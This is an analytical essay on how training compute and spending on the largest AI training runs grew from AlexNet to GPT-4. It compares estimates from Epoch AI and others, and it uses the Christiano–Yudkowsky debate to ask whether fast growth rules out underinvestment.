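Including the two Go programs hardly changes the average growth rate over fourteen years, but it lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3 if the trend lines have to meet. Allowing a jump between the lines raises the recent rate again. Without the Go programs, the fits with and without a jump score within two points of each other, which is too small a difference to choose between them. The evidence that growth slowed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it slowed.

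It makes sense to exclude the programs when measuring how fast typical training runs grew. But they belong in any account of how much compute developers were prepared to use, because DeepMind did use that much in 2017.

These fits don't directly test the jump from 2015 to 2016, because Epoch AI allowed only one break in each and the best-fitting break came later. Epoch AI was also unsure why growth slowed, but suggested that training runs before 2018 might have been small relative to the compute available.

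Later models support the slower rate. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from there, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25. The prediction for Gemini Ultra would have been about six times too high with growth of 6.9-fold a year, and more than 30 times too high with a doubling every 3.4 months.

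Epoch AI's newest estimate, which covers only the five largest language models at any given time, is that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. This range overlaps with the one for all frontier models since 2018, so the estimate is not evidence that growth has returned to its earlier pace.

The table below lists the main estimates by period and sample. Lyzhov's figures are those that Sevilla and colleagues report.

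| Period | Sample | Growth a year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 milestone models | 1.5-fold | 21.3 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2012 to 2018 | 15 compute-heavy results | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
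| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 milestone models | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2018 to 2020 | OpenAI's series with seven newer models | Less than 1.4-fold | More than 24 months | Lyzhov |
| 2010 to June 2020 | Running top ten | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months | Epoch AI |
| 2010 to May 2024 | Running top ten | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months | Epoch AI |
| About 2018 to May 2024 | Running top ten without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
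| About 2018 to May 2024 | Running top ten with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months | Epoch AI |
| Since 2020 | Five largest language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

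## How much of the growth was growth in spending

Underinvestment is about money and effort, but the trends in the previous sections are for compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Better chips can increase compute on a flat budget, so growth in compute is evidence about investment only to the extent that it came from higher spending.

### Converting compute into dollars

The conversion starts from an identity:

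compute = spending × operations per dollar

Growth in spending is growth in compute divided by growth in price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. Compute in OpenAI's series grew 11.5-fold a year, so if price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, spending grew about 8.2-fold a year (11.5/1.4).

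The estimate of spending growth isn't very sensitive to how fast compute per dollar improved. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, reports Ryan Carey's finding that compute per dollar grew 4 to 12 times more slowly than compute. If that refers to doubling times, compute per dollar doubled every 14 to 42 months and spending grew six- to ninefold a year. Compute per dollar matters more when compute grows slowly. For the large-scale models of 2015 to 2022, whose compute grew 2.3-fold a year, it would account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, versus about a seventh for OpenAI's series.

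A second identity breaks compute down physically:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Using more chips or training for longer costs more money, because a chip training one model can't be used for anything else during that time. Faster chips and higher utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves) raise compute without necessarily raising the cost.

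### From two graphics cards to millions of dollars

AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000 together. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. By that estimate, the hardware bill had risen between 1,000-fold and 9,000-fold. Compute rose 300,000-fold, so longer runs, better chips and better utilisation account for the remaining factor of 33 to 300.

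Longer training runs account for part of the growth in compute. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days, or 7.3 times as long.

| Source of growth | If the largest run used $1 million of hardware | If it used $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hardware bill | 1,000 times | 9,000 times |
| Longer training | 7.3 times | 7.3 times |
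| Better chips for the price, and better utilisation | 41 times | 4.6 times |
| Total | 300,000 times | 300,000 times |

Five years of improvement at 1.33 to 1.4-fold a year is a factor of about 4 to 6, so ordinary progress in chips would be enough if the hardware cost $9 million. If it cost $1 million, the chips or the way they were used must have improved much faster than the general trend. That is possible, because DeepMind used Google's specialised TPUs.

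The cost of a run depends on the cost of the hardware and how long the run uses it. Multiplying the first two rows of the table shows that spending rose 7,300- to 66,000-fold over 61 months, or about six- to ninefold a year. This agrees with the conversion from price-performance.

But the hardware may have cost more than OpenAI thought. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) cites a 2017 *Wired* article in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero at up to $35 million. Epoch considered the article relatively untrustworthy because it gave no direct source for the figure. If the figure is right, higher hardware spending and a longer training run together explain a 255,000-fold rise in compute, and better chips account for almost none of the growth.

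On the $35 million figure, spending grew almost 12-fold a year, about as fast as compute, so compute per dollar barely improved. Part of the reason is probably that AlexNet ran on gaming cards, which are cheap for their speed, while later developers used data-centre chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 40% as many operations per dollar as the trend for all graphics chips. Switching to them would have cancelled about half of five years' improvement in operations per dollar.

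### Three prices for one training run

Published cost estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they measure different things. The purchase price is what a developer pays for all the hardware. The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that one run uses up. The cloud price is what an outsider would pay to rent the same machines.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, estimated the price of training AlphaGo Zero on rented cloud hardware. DeepMind had reported 4.9 million practice games in three days, with about 0.4 seconds of computing per move, but not how many machines played them. At 211 moves a game, the work required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. Renting those 6,380 TPUs for three days at $6.50 an hour each would have cost about $3 million. The 40-day version played 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so the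 post doubled the time per move and estimated a cost of $35 million.

The same calculation implies that the 40-day run used about 5,700 TPUs. Google didn't sell these chips, but *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each first-generation chip cost the company about $5,500, the geometric mean of a $2,650 manufacturing cost and the $11,263 price of an equivalent graphics chip. At that price the TPUs would have cost about $31 million, close to the hardware figure in *Wired*. A 40-day run takes up about 5% of a two-year working life, so its share of their cost is about $1.7 million. Epoch AI got $1.5 million by dividing the program's training compute by the number of operations a dollar bought in 2017.

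The two $35 million figures therefore match only by coincidence, since one is a purchase price and the other is a rental bill. The rental bill is a poor estimate of what DeepMind spent, because renting a single TPU for two years at $6.50 an hour would cost about $114,000, or 20 times the estimated cost of the chip.

Epoch AI nevertheless suspected that its $1.5 million estimate was too low. It assumed that DeepMind also used the chips for other projects, which together needed about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and put the program's true cost at roughly $17 million or more. That figure is reasonable if AlphaGo Zero accounted for about half of the chips' lifetime use, but $1.7 million is much closer if Google kept them busy for two years. None of these estimates establishes how Google used its TPUs after the run.

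The estimates for GPT-3 are easier to reconcile. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 post for the cloud company Lambda, Li estimated that training would take a single Nvidia V100 chip 355 years and cost $4.6 million. Epoch AI estimated $1.1 million for the same model and chip. Li used Lambda's rental price of $1.50 an hour, while Epoch spread a purchase price of about $9,000 over two years, or $0.52 an hour. Li also assumed 25% utilisation, while Epoch assumed 35%. The prices differ by a factor of 2.9 and the utilisation rates by a factor of 1.4, which together explain the gap.

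For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) calculated a cloud price of $3.2 million, based on 384 TPUs running for 44 days at $8 an hour each. A figure of $12 million also circulates, but at the same hourly price it would require 1.5 million TPU-hours, compared with The Register's total of about 406,000. The higher figure must therefore be based on more training or a much higher hourly price.

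| System | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system, 2016 | $300,000 | Amortised hardware (Epoch AI) |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $1.5 million | Amortised hardware (Epoch AI) |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Up to $35 million | Hardware purchase (*Wired*, cited by Epoch AI) |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $35 million | Cloud rental (*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*) |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | $3.2 million | Cloud rental (The Register) |
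| GPT-3, 2020 | $1.1 million | Amortised hardware (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | Cloud rental (Li) |

For a test based on returns, the amortised cost is usually the right measure, because it approximates what the developer gave up to make the run. The purchase price is better evidence of how much money a company was willing to risk. The cloud price matters for academics and others outside the large companies who had to rent. Comparing one model's amortised cost with another's cloud price can make spending appear to grow when it didn't, or hide real growth.

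### Spending across many models

Two studies avoid that problem by applying the same method to a whole series of models. The earlier, Epoch AI's from 2023, covers the final training runs of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It calculates

cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

with utilisation fixed at 35% and hardware lifetime at two years. In 2017 a dollar of hardware bought roughly 10^10 operations a second, which at those settings comes to about 2 × 10^17 operations over its life. One version of the calculation takes price-performance from the trend for all graphics chips. The other uses the actual chips, but covers only the 48 systems known to have trained on Nvidia hardware. Combining the two, Epoch found that spending per run grew 3.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.3 to 3.6.

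Cottier and colleagues studied 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They measured the value that hardware lost during each run, assuming that a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year, and added the cost of electricity and of networking between servers. This amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year. Costs based on purchase prices and on cloud prices each grew 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of price affects the growth rate much less than it affects the cost of a single model. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slightly faster rate, equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

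| Sample | Period | Growth in spending a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 milestone systems, trend prices (Epoch AI) | 2009 to August 2015 | 3.5-fold | 2.2 to 5.6 |
| 9 milestone systems, actual chips (Epoch AI) | 2009 to August 2015 | 6.9-fold | 4.1 to 13.8 |
| 101 milestone systems, trend prices (Epoch AI) | September 2015 to 2022 | 2.8-fold | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 39 milestone systems, actual chips (Epoch AI) | September 2015 to 2022 | 2.2-fold | 1.4 to 3.5 |
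| 25 large-scale systems, trend prices (Epoch AI) | October 2015 to June 2022 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 41 frontier models (Cottier and colleagues) | October 2015 to 2023 | 2.4-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| 22 frontier models not trained on TPUs (Cottier and colleagues) | October 2015 to 2023 | 3.0-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 |

None of the rates after 2015 comes close to eight-fold a year, because the expensive projects started with high spending, just as they started with high compute. Epoch's fitted line for large-scale systems begins at $30,000 in October 2015, when its line for all systems was at about $33. This 900-fold gap is the jump in compute from the previous section, expressed in dollars. Epoch's method can't show whether the companies behind the jump paid less for their chips than others did, because it applies the same price to every buyer at a given date.

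The lowest rate in the table, 1.6-fold, is probably too low for the frontier. Epoch's large-scale group gives a lot of weight to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero near the start. Cottier and colleagues tested a similar selection rule, based on distance from the compute trend, and found that it left out many earlier frontier models and flattened the cost trend. Their own 2.4-fold rate has a different weakness as an estimate for the period before 2020, because it also covers GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which cost far more than any model from the 2010s.

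By Epoch AI's estimates, no system cost more to train than AlphaGo Zero, at $1.5 million, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG reached $2.1 million in late 2021, so the record cost grew by about 9% a year between the two. Among systems trained on Nvidia chips, a group that excludes the Go programs, the record rose from $300,000 for Google's translation system in September 2016 to $1.1 million for GPT-3 in May 2020, or about 1.4-fold a year. In both series, spending on the most expensive run rose steeply until 2016 or 2017 and then much more slowly.

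### Chips, training time and chip speed since 2018

Epoch AI used the second identity to break down the growth in frontier compute since 2018, fitting a separate trend to each physical factor.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | About 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | About 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | About 27% |

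The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute, because developers didn't disclose all three factors for every model. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Epoch left out utilisation because it considered the 22 models with an estimate too few. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among those models.

More chips and longer runs together raised chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year. If the cost of a chip-hour had stayed constant, spending would have grown at the same rate, which is close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4-fold. The agreement is a useful check because the two studies calculate different things, although their data overlap.

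Epoch's breakdown covers only the last two years before 2020, and the mix was different earlier. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the number of chips rose from two to about 5,700, if the blog post's reconstruction is right. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about 63% of the 300,000-fold rise in training compute, longer training for 16%, and faster chips and better utilisation for the remaining 21%. After 2018, developers relied less on buying or borrowing additional machines and more on running them for longer.

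### How fast spending per run grew

Between 2012 and 2017, spending on the most compute-heavy runs grew roughly six- to ninefold a year, and perhaps almost 12-fold if DeepMind's hardware really cost $35 million. For milestone systems in general, the best-supported growth rate before late 2015 is about 3.5-fold a year. Spending on frontier models since then has grown about 2.4-fold a year, although the record for a single run barely rose between 2017 and 2021.

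Individual estimates are much less certain than these rates. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for the amortised cost of models trained on graphics chips, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. They checked their method against OPT-175B, a 2022 language model from Meta. Its training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while their method gave an amortised cost of $700,000 and a cloud cost of $1.5 million. Epoch AI thought the true costs in its own study were probably about twice its estimates from actual chips, and possibly ten times as high.

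An error that applies equally to every model, such as a wrong hardware lifetime, doesn't change the estimated growth rate. An error in the cost of the first or last model does change it, but the effect is spread over the whole period. If the ratio between the costs of AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of ten, and the estimated growth rate were 8-fold a year, the true rate could be as low as 5-fold or as high as 13-fold. Even 5-fold a year is much faster than chips improved.

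Extrapolating the rate beyond 2017 is much riskier than measuring it. Lohn and Musser's 2022 brief combined a 3.4-month doubling time for compute with a four-year doubling time for price-performance, which implies that spending grew about tenfold a year. The brief projected a cost of $450 million for the most expensive run of 2021. Epoch AI was 70% confident that the actual cost was less than a tenth of that.

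## What the largest training runs leave out

The growth rates in the previous sections mostly describe the most expensive individual training runs. A claim that AI was underfunded is about total spending on the field by laboratories and companies, which can stay flat while the largest run grows.

### The largest run, the laboratory and the field

The argument about underinvestment tends to merge the cost of the largest run, one laboratory's budget for compute, and the whole field's investment. A simple identity connects the largest run to either total:

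largest run = total spending × the largest run's share of the total

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on 100 training runs at $10,000 each. The next year it makes one run at $100,000 and 90 at $10,000. The cost of its largest run has risen tenfold, but its total spending hasn't changed.

| | Largest run | Other runs | Total | Share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $10,000 | 99 at $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
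| Second year, flat budget | $100,000 | 90 at $10,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Third year, flat budget | $1 million | None | $1 million | 100% |
| Second year, if the laboratory adds runs instead | $10,000 | 999 at $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |

The largest run's share of training spending can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing forever. In the real field, that limit is too high to show much about whether total spending grew. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero used up about $1.5 million of hardware, so a field that spent a constant few million dollars a year on training could in principle have produced the whole rise since AlexNet by putting more and more of its money into one run.

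Ordinary milestone models are better evidence than the largest runs that total spending grew. Their cost per run also rose, roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a typical run costs about 240 times as much after five years, so total spending could have stayed flat only if laboratories had made about 1/240 as many runs.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which spending grows but the record stays the same. The years from 2017 to 2020 somewhat resembled this case, because the record stalled while milestone models in general kept growing.

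Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power still had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10 to 15%. Its compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025, so the growth of even a leading laboratory's total compute would overstate the field's growth.

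### Costs outside the final run

Sevilla and colleagues exclude the trial runs that developers use to choose settings such as the number of layers, because papers often don't report those runs.

Google's 2019 language model T5 gives a rough idea of how much computing spending the largest training runs leave out. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole project might have cost $10 million at cloud prices. The final run probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, since Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found no language model above that level before Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. At the price per operation in Li's estimate for GPT-3, 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $1.5 million. On these figures, at least 85% of the project's computing bill went on something other than the final run. This percentage is rough because Li priced a different company's chips.

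OpenAI's budget was also much larger than the cost of its best-known run. Sevilla and colleagues mention that the company received $500 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, enough for about 110 runs at Li's price for GPT-3. Yet after training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left some test-set text in the training data, and they reported that retraining the model was infeasible because of the cost. This suggests that a few million dollars was still a lot for one run in 2020. It doesn't show that OpenAI had reached its spending limit, because fixing a flaw is worth less than having the model in the first place.

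Salaries matter most at the start of the series, when compute was growing but was still a very small part of what research cost. Epoch AI's 2023 cost study estimates that AlexNet's final training run used up $8 to $9 of hardware, which is less than a researcher earns in a day. If the developers' time cost $100,000 (an invented figure), using ten times as much compute would have raised the project's cost by less than 0.1%.

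Image and language projects learned from pictures and text that people had already produced, and training compute doesn't include the cost of collecting or labelling them. A Go program makes its own data by playing, and its training compute includes the compute for those games. Training compute therefore exaggerates how much more developers invested in games than in language.

The record also omits systems that companies never described. OpenAI suggested in 2018 that runs on AlphaGo Zero's scale "may already be happening in a production context". Sevilla and colleagues list undisclosed models among the possible reasons for the apparent slowdown after 2016. Rahman and colleagues found that security companies and sellers of business software often keep technical details private, and they could not tell how many large models the laboratories had kept secret. The selection rules add a bias in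 the other direction. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the current page for the institute's database, lists a development cost above $1 million as one of the grounds for calling a model notable, so an expensive project can qualify on cost alone.

The count also excludes running finished models, which can take up a large part of a company's chips. Because of all these omissions, the largest runs understate the level of investment in AI, possibly by a lot. The omissions give little indication of how fast the missing spending grew.

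### The shift from universities to companies

The best evidence on who made the large runs comes from Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They took about 650 notable models from the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues started and sorted them by the developers' institutions. They excluded models that qualified as notable only because of wide use or a notable deployment, since companies can reach customers more easily and would have dominated that group. They counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time.

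University teams produced around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have dominated since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Joint teams have accounted for about 20% since 2012.

These are shares of models, not of money. Universities' share could have fallen even if they had doubled their budgets every year, as long as companies tripled theirs. The invented laboratory gave up ten small runs to do its large one, but companies mostly brought their own money and data centres. Google didn't reduce university grants by training a Go program. That makes it more likely that the field's total rose along with the record.

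Besides money, Besiroglu and colleagues point to other differences between industry and academic labs, including engineers who can keep large clusters working and the cheap or free access that researchers at cloud companies have to their employers' machines. Academics also work on a wider range of problems, some of which need little compute. A university that trained no large models in 2018 may have lacked the money, or its researchers may have preferred to work on other problems.

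Universities were divided as well. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their participation in major AI conferences after 2012. They attribute the widening gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to access to computing power.

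The concentration of the largest training runs in companies is most relevant to whether investment in AI was too low from society's point of view. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public computing resources for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as research on safety and on models for neglected tropical diseases. Company training runs could have grown rapidly even if no one was funding such work.

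### What the largest runs were for

A field can also spend a lot on the wrong things. The table below lists some of the largest runs from 2016 to 2019, along with the main language models of the period. All but the last two estimates are from Epoch AI's database.

| System | Date | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | Translation | 6.9 × 10^21 |
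| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | Design of image networks | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Go | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Libratus | January 2017 | Poker | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Go | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Go, chess and shogi | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| GPT | June 2018 | Language modelling | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| BigGAN-deep | September 2018 | Image generation | 3.0 × 10^21 |
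| BERT-Large | October 2018 | Language modelling | 2.9 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Language modelling | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| MnasNet | May 2019 | Design of image networks | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | 2.0 × 10^23 (Lyzhov) |
| T5 | 2019 | Language modelling | Below 10^23 |

Up to May 2019, the game-playing programs in the table used about 290 times as much compute as GPT, BERT-Large and GPT-2 together. AlphaGo Zero accounts for almost two thirds of the game-playing total, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is about twice the one Carey used. If that estimate were halved, the game-playing programs would still have used about 200 times as much compute as the three language models.

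Sources disagree on whether AlphaStar's training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues list AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the only game-playing models above that threshold, but Lyzhov calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar in a comment on *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). He assumed that its TPUs ran at 33% of their top speed. If they ran at about 16% or less, AlphaStar would fall below the threshold.

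Developers used little compute for general-purpose language modelling, in which a system learns from large amounts of ordinary text and is then adapted to many tasks. They used more for translation, which already had a product behind it. Google's translation system was the largest run of 2016 in the table, and it used more than four times as much compute as GPT-2 did over two years later.

### How language models caught up

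Training compute grew faster for language models than for the field as a whole. Epoch AI found that it grew 9.5-fold a year for notable language models between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% range of 7.4 to 12.2, compared with 4.1-fold a year for all notable models since 2010. The language model series starts with the transformer because Epoch had only 21 estimates for earlier language models. It therefore excludes Google's earlier translation system, which would have made the starting level look higher.

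Growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models at any given time slowed around the middle of 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Epoch's range for the date is April 2019 to December 2021. Compute then grew about 5-fold a year if the two trend lines have to meet, or 6.7-fold if the fit allows a jump between them. Epoch tentatively suggests that language models started with relatively little compute, scaled up quickly once they became popular, and then slowed when they reached the compute frontier for AI in general.

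OpenAI's models show the catch-up. GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT had two years earlier, or growth of about 130-fold a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch fitted a single line through five flagship models and got 10.9-fold a year, with a range of 4 to 63, but five models are too few for a reliable trend.

Over a longer period, the difference between language and other areas is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues found that from 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language and every 6.0 months for vision, but the ranges for these estimates overlap. They found no consistent trend for games.

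Tracking only the largest training runs can hide both the neglect of one part of the field and that part's later growth. By early 2018, the largest runs had been growing extraordinarily fast for years, but the first GPT, published that June, used about 1/19,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. This part, language models, then grew faster than anything else in the field. OpenAI scaled up its language models 17,000-fold in two years, but by Epoch's estimates GPT-3 still used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so the record for training compute did not rise at all in that time.

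If the complaint is about how the field divided its money, the field could have addressed it by reallocating existing spending as well as by spending more. DeepMind used as many operations on Go in 2017 as OpenAI used on GPT-3 in 2020. But DeepMind could not simply have used the same chips to train a language model of that size, because a very large network has to be split across chips that constantly exchange results, while thousands of practice games can run separately. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the methods for splitting a network as hard to design and implement, and the main ones they cite are from 2019.

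### Whether anyone had reason to prefer language

By early 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed that 81 models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and 69 of them were language models.

A funder in early 2017 had much less evidence to work from. Games offered a clear measure of success, unlimited practice data, work that spread easily over many chips, and publicity. Lohn and Musser describe how the largest models were first built for image recognition, where researchers soon learned that more compute reliably improved results, then for games, and for language only after the transformer appeared. Even the transformer was an ambiguous signal, since it began as a translation model and had needed very little compute.

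Most research on scale itself came after DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. Of the six works Sevilla and colleagues cite on the relationship between AI capabilities and scale, one is from 2017, two are from 2019, and three are from 2020 and 2021. Their list isn't exhaustive, and a laboratory could have had unpublished results, but the list suggests that little public evidence supported scaling at the time.

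More evidence was available by the end of 2018. BERT became a standard starting point for language research, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Its popularity showed that general-purpose language models were useful, though not that one a hundred times larger would be worth the cost. Developers still scaled up quickly. GPT-2 used about 80 times as much compute as GPT had eight months earlier, and Google may have spent millions of dollars on T5 the same year. Given what was publicly known before mid-2017, it is hard to fault developers for preferring Go. The case that they misjudged the returns at the time is strongest for 2018 and 2019, when the first general-purpose models had worked but their training runs were still hundreds of times smaller than AlphaGo Zero's.

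## The argument that fast growth rules out neglect

The complaint that developers neglected language models in 2018 and 2019 meets an obvious reply: a field that multiplies its largest budgets several times over every year is getting plenty of attention. As an argument, the reply has three steps:

1. Spending on frontier training runs rose several-fold a year.
2. Growth that fast shows that investors were responding to returns.
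3. A field whose investors respond to returns is not underinvested.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published it in quite this form. But the idea behind its last step, that investors rarely leave large gains unclaimed, is important in a well-known debate about the future of AI.

The claim about spending is mostly true, since spending on the largest runs grew roughly six- to ninefold a year until 2017, though much more slowly afterwards. The argument's other two steps are more doubtful.

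### Christiano and Yudkowsky on unclaimed gains

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about how suddenly advanced AI will change the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, Scott Alexander gives the common-sense reason for this prediction. Anyone who can build something remarkable could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and it would still have been valuable.

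Christiano's essay applies the same reasoning to investors. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a weaker AI, which would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. On this view, a gigantic gain can't appear suddenly, because other people will already have collected the smaller gains that lead up to it.

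But Christiano was describing a future with far more money in AI. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in September 2021, he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected trillions by the time AI transformed the economy. His view of the 2010s was almost the opposite of what the argument needs. Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo as a sudden leap, and Christiano replied that the leap was possible because so few people had worked on Go, where a large laboratory was now competing with the work of individual programmers.

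Christiano also estimated the size of the leap. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's later program stood about 3,200 points above the level of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. Some of that came from faster hardware, and the ratings probably exaggerate the gain, but his best guess was still that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

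Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if a field that had spent $100 billion in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in one year, presumably because competitors would not have had time to find the easy gains. His reasoning therefore can't support the claim that fast growth before 2020 ruled out neglect. It also doesn't show that Go was underfunded, since a better Go program had no obvious market.

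Yudkowsky doubted that even a huge total budget leaves no area neglected. He pointed out that companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a corporation's TPUs was trying to build a similar system. In his view, advances often come "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He also thought investors were slower than Christiano assumed. Financial markets have far more participants than AI does, but he believed they had reacted late to Covid-19 and to the trouble in mortgages.

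Past cases can't easily settle this disagreement, because whether a field looks neglected depends on where one draws its borders. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly busy field. Anyone who finds an unclaimed gain can say afterwards that its part of the field was neglected. AI in 2017 can be described as a busy field of large training runs or as a nearly empty field of large general-purpose language models. Still, neither man's account of AlphaGo suggests that investors had already claimed the gains available in the 2010s.

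### Why budgets rose

Rising budgets are some evidence that developers were responding to returns, but there are other explanations. Jeremy Howard's was that researchers use whatever machines they can get. Another is prestige, which Yudkowsky described as the reason small groups built game-playing programs. Prestige is a kind of return, but a company can gain it at its rivals' expense, and it is a poor measure of what AI research was worth to anyone else.

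In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he would be surprised if spending on research and development regularly produced something worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return would not surprise him in a project that someone had picked out because it worked. This amounts to a more direct test, but applying it to the years before 2020 would require a value for the result of each large run, including the failures. Even the estimates of what AlphaGo Zero cost are uncertain, and there seems to be no comparable estimate of what it was worth to DeepMind.

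### A model of catching up

Investors can respond to returns and still spend far less than the ideal amount. Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, it goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight. He uses the example to explain why Christiano expects few such leaps in AI, since a company that cares about profit wouldn't overlook something so obvious for years. But if such a leap does happen, the speed of the growth is a sign of how much the company had been missing.

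A simple model makes the point more precise. Suppose investors raise spending faster the further it is below the ideal budget:

growth rate of spending = k × ln(ideal budget / actual budget)

The constant k measures how quickly they respond. In terms of yearly growth factors, this is the same as

g = (ideal budget / actual budget)^k

The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates for AI. Let k be 0.2 a year, and let the ideal budget stay fixed at 100,000 times the initial level of spending. Since 100,000^0.2 = 10, spending starts out growing at a rate of tenfold a year. As it rises, the logarithm of the gap shrinks by a constant proportion:

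ln(gap after t years) = ln(100,000) × e^(−0.2t)

After five years the ideal budget is still about 69 times actual spending, which is growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. After ten years the ideal budget is a little under five times actual spending, and growth has slowed to a factor of 1.4 a year. The field is underinvested throughout, even though these investors respond to returns throughout, and spending grows fastest when the shortfall is largest. The third step of the argument therefore fails as a general rule.

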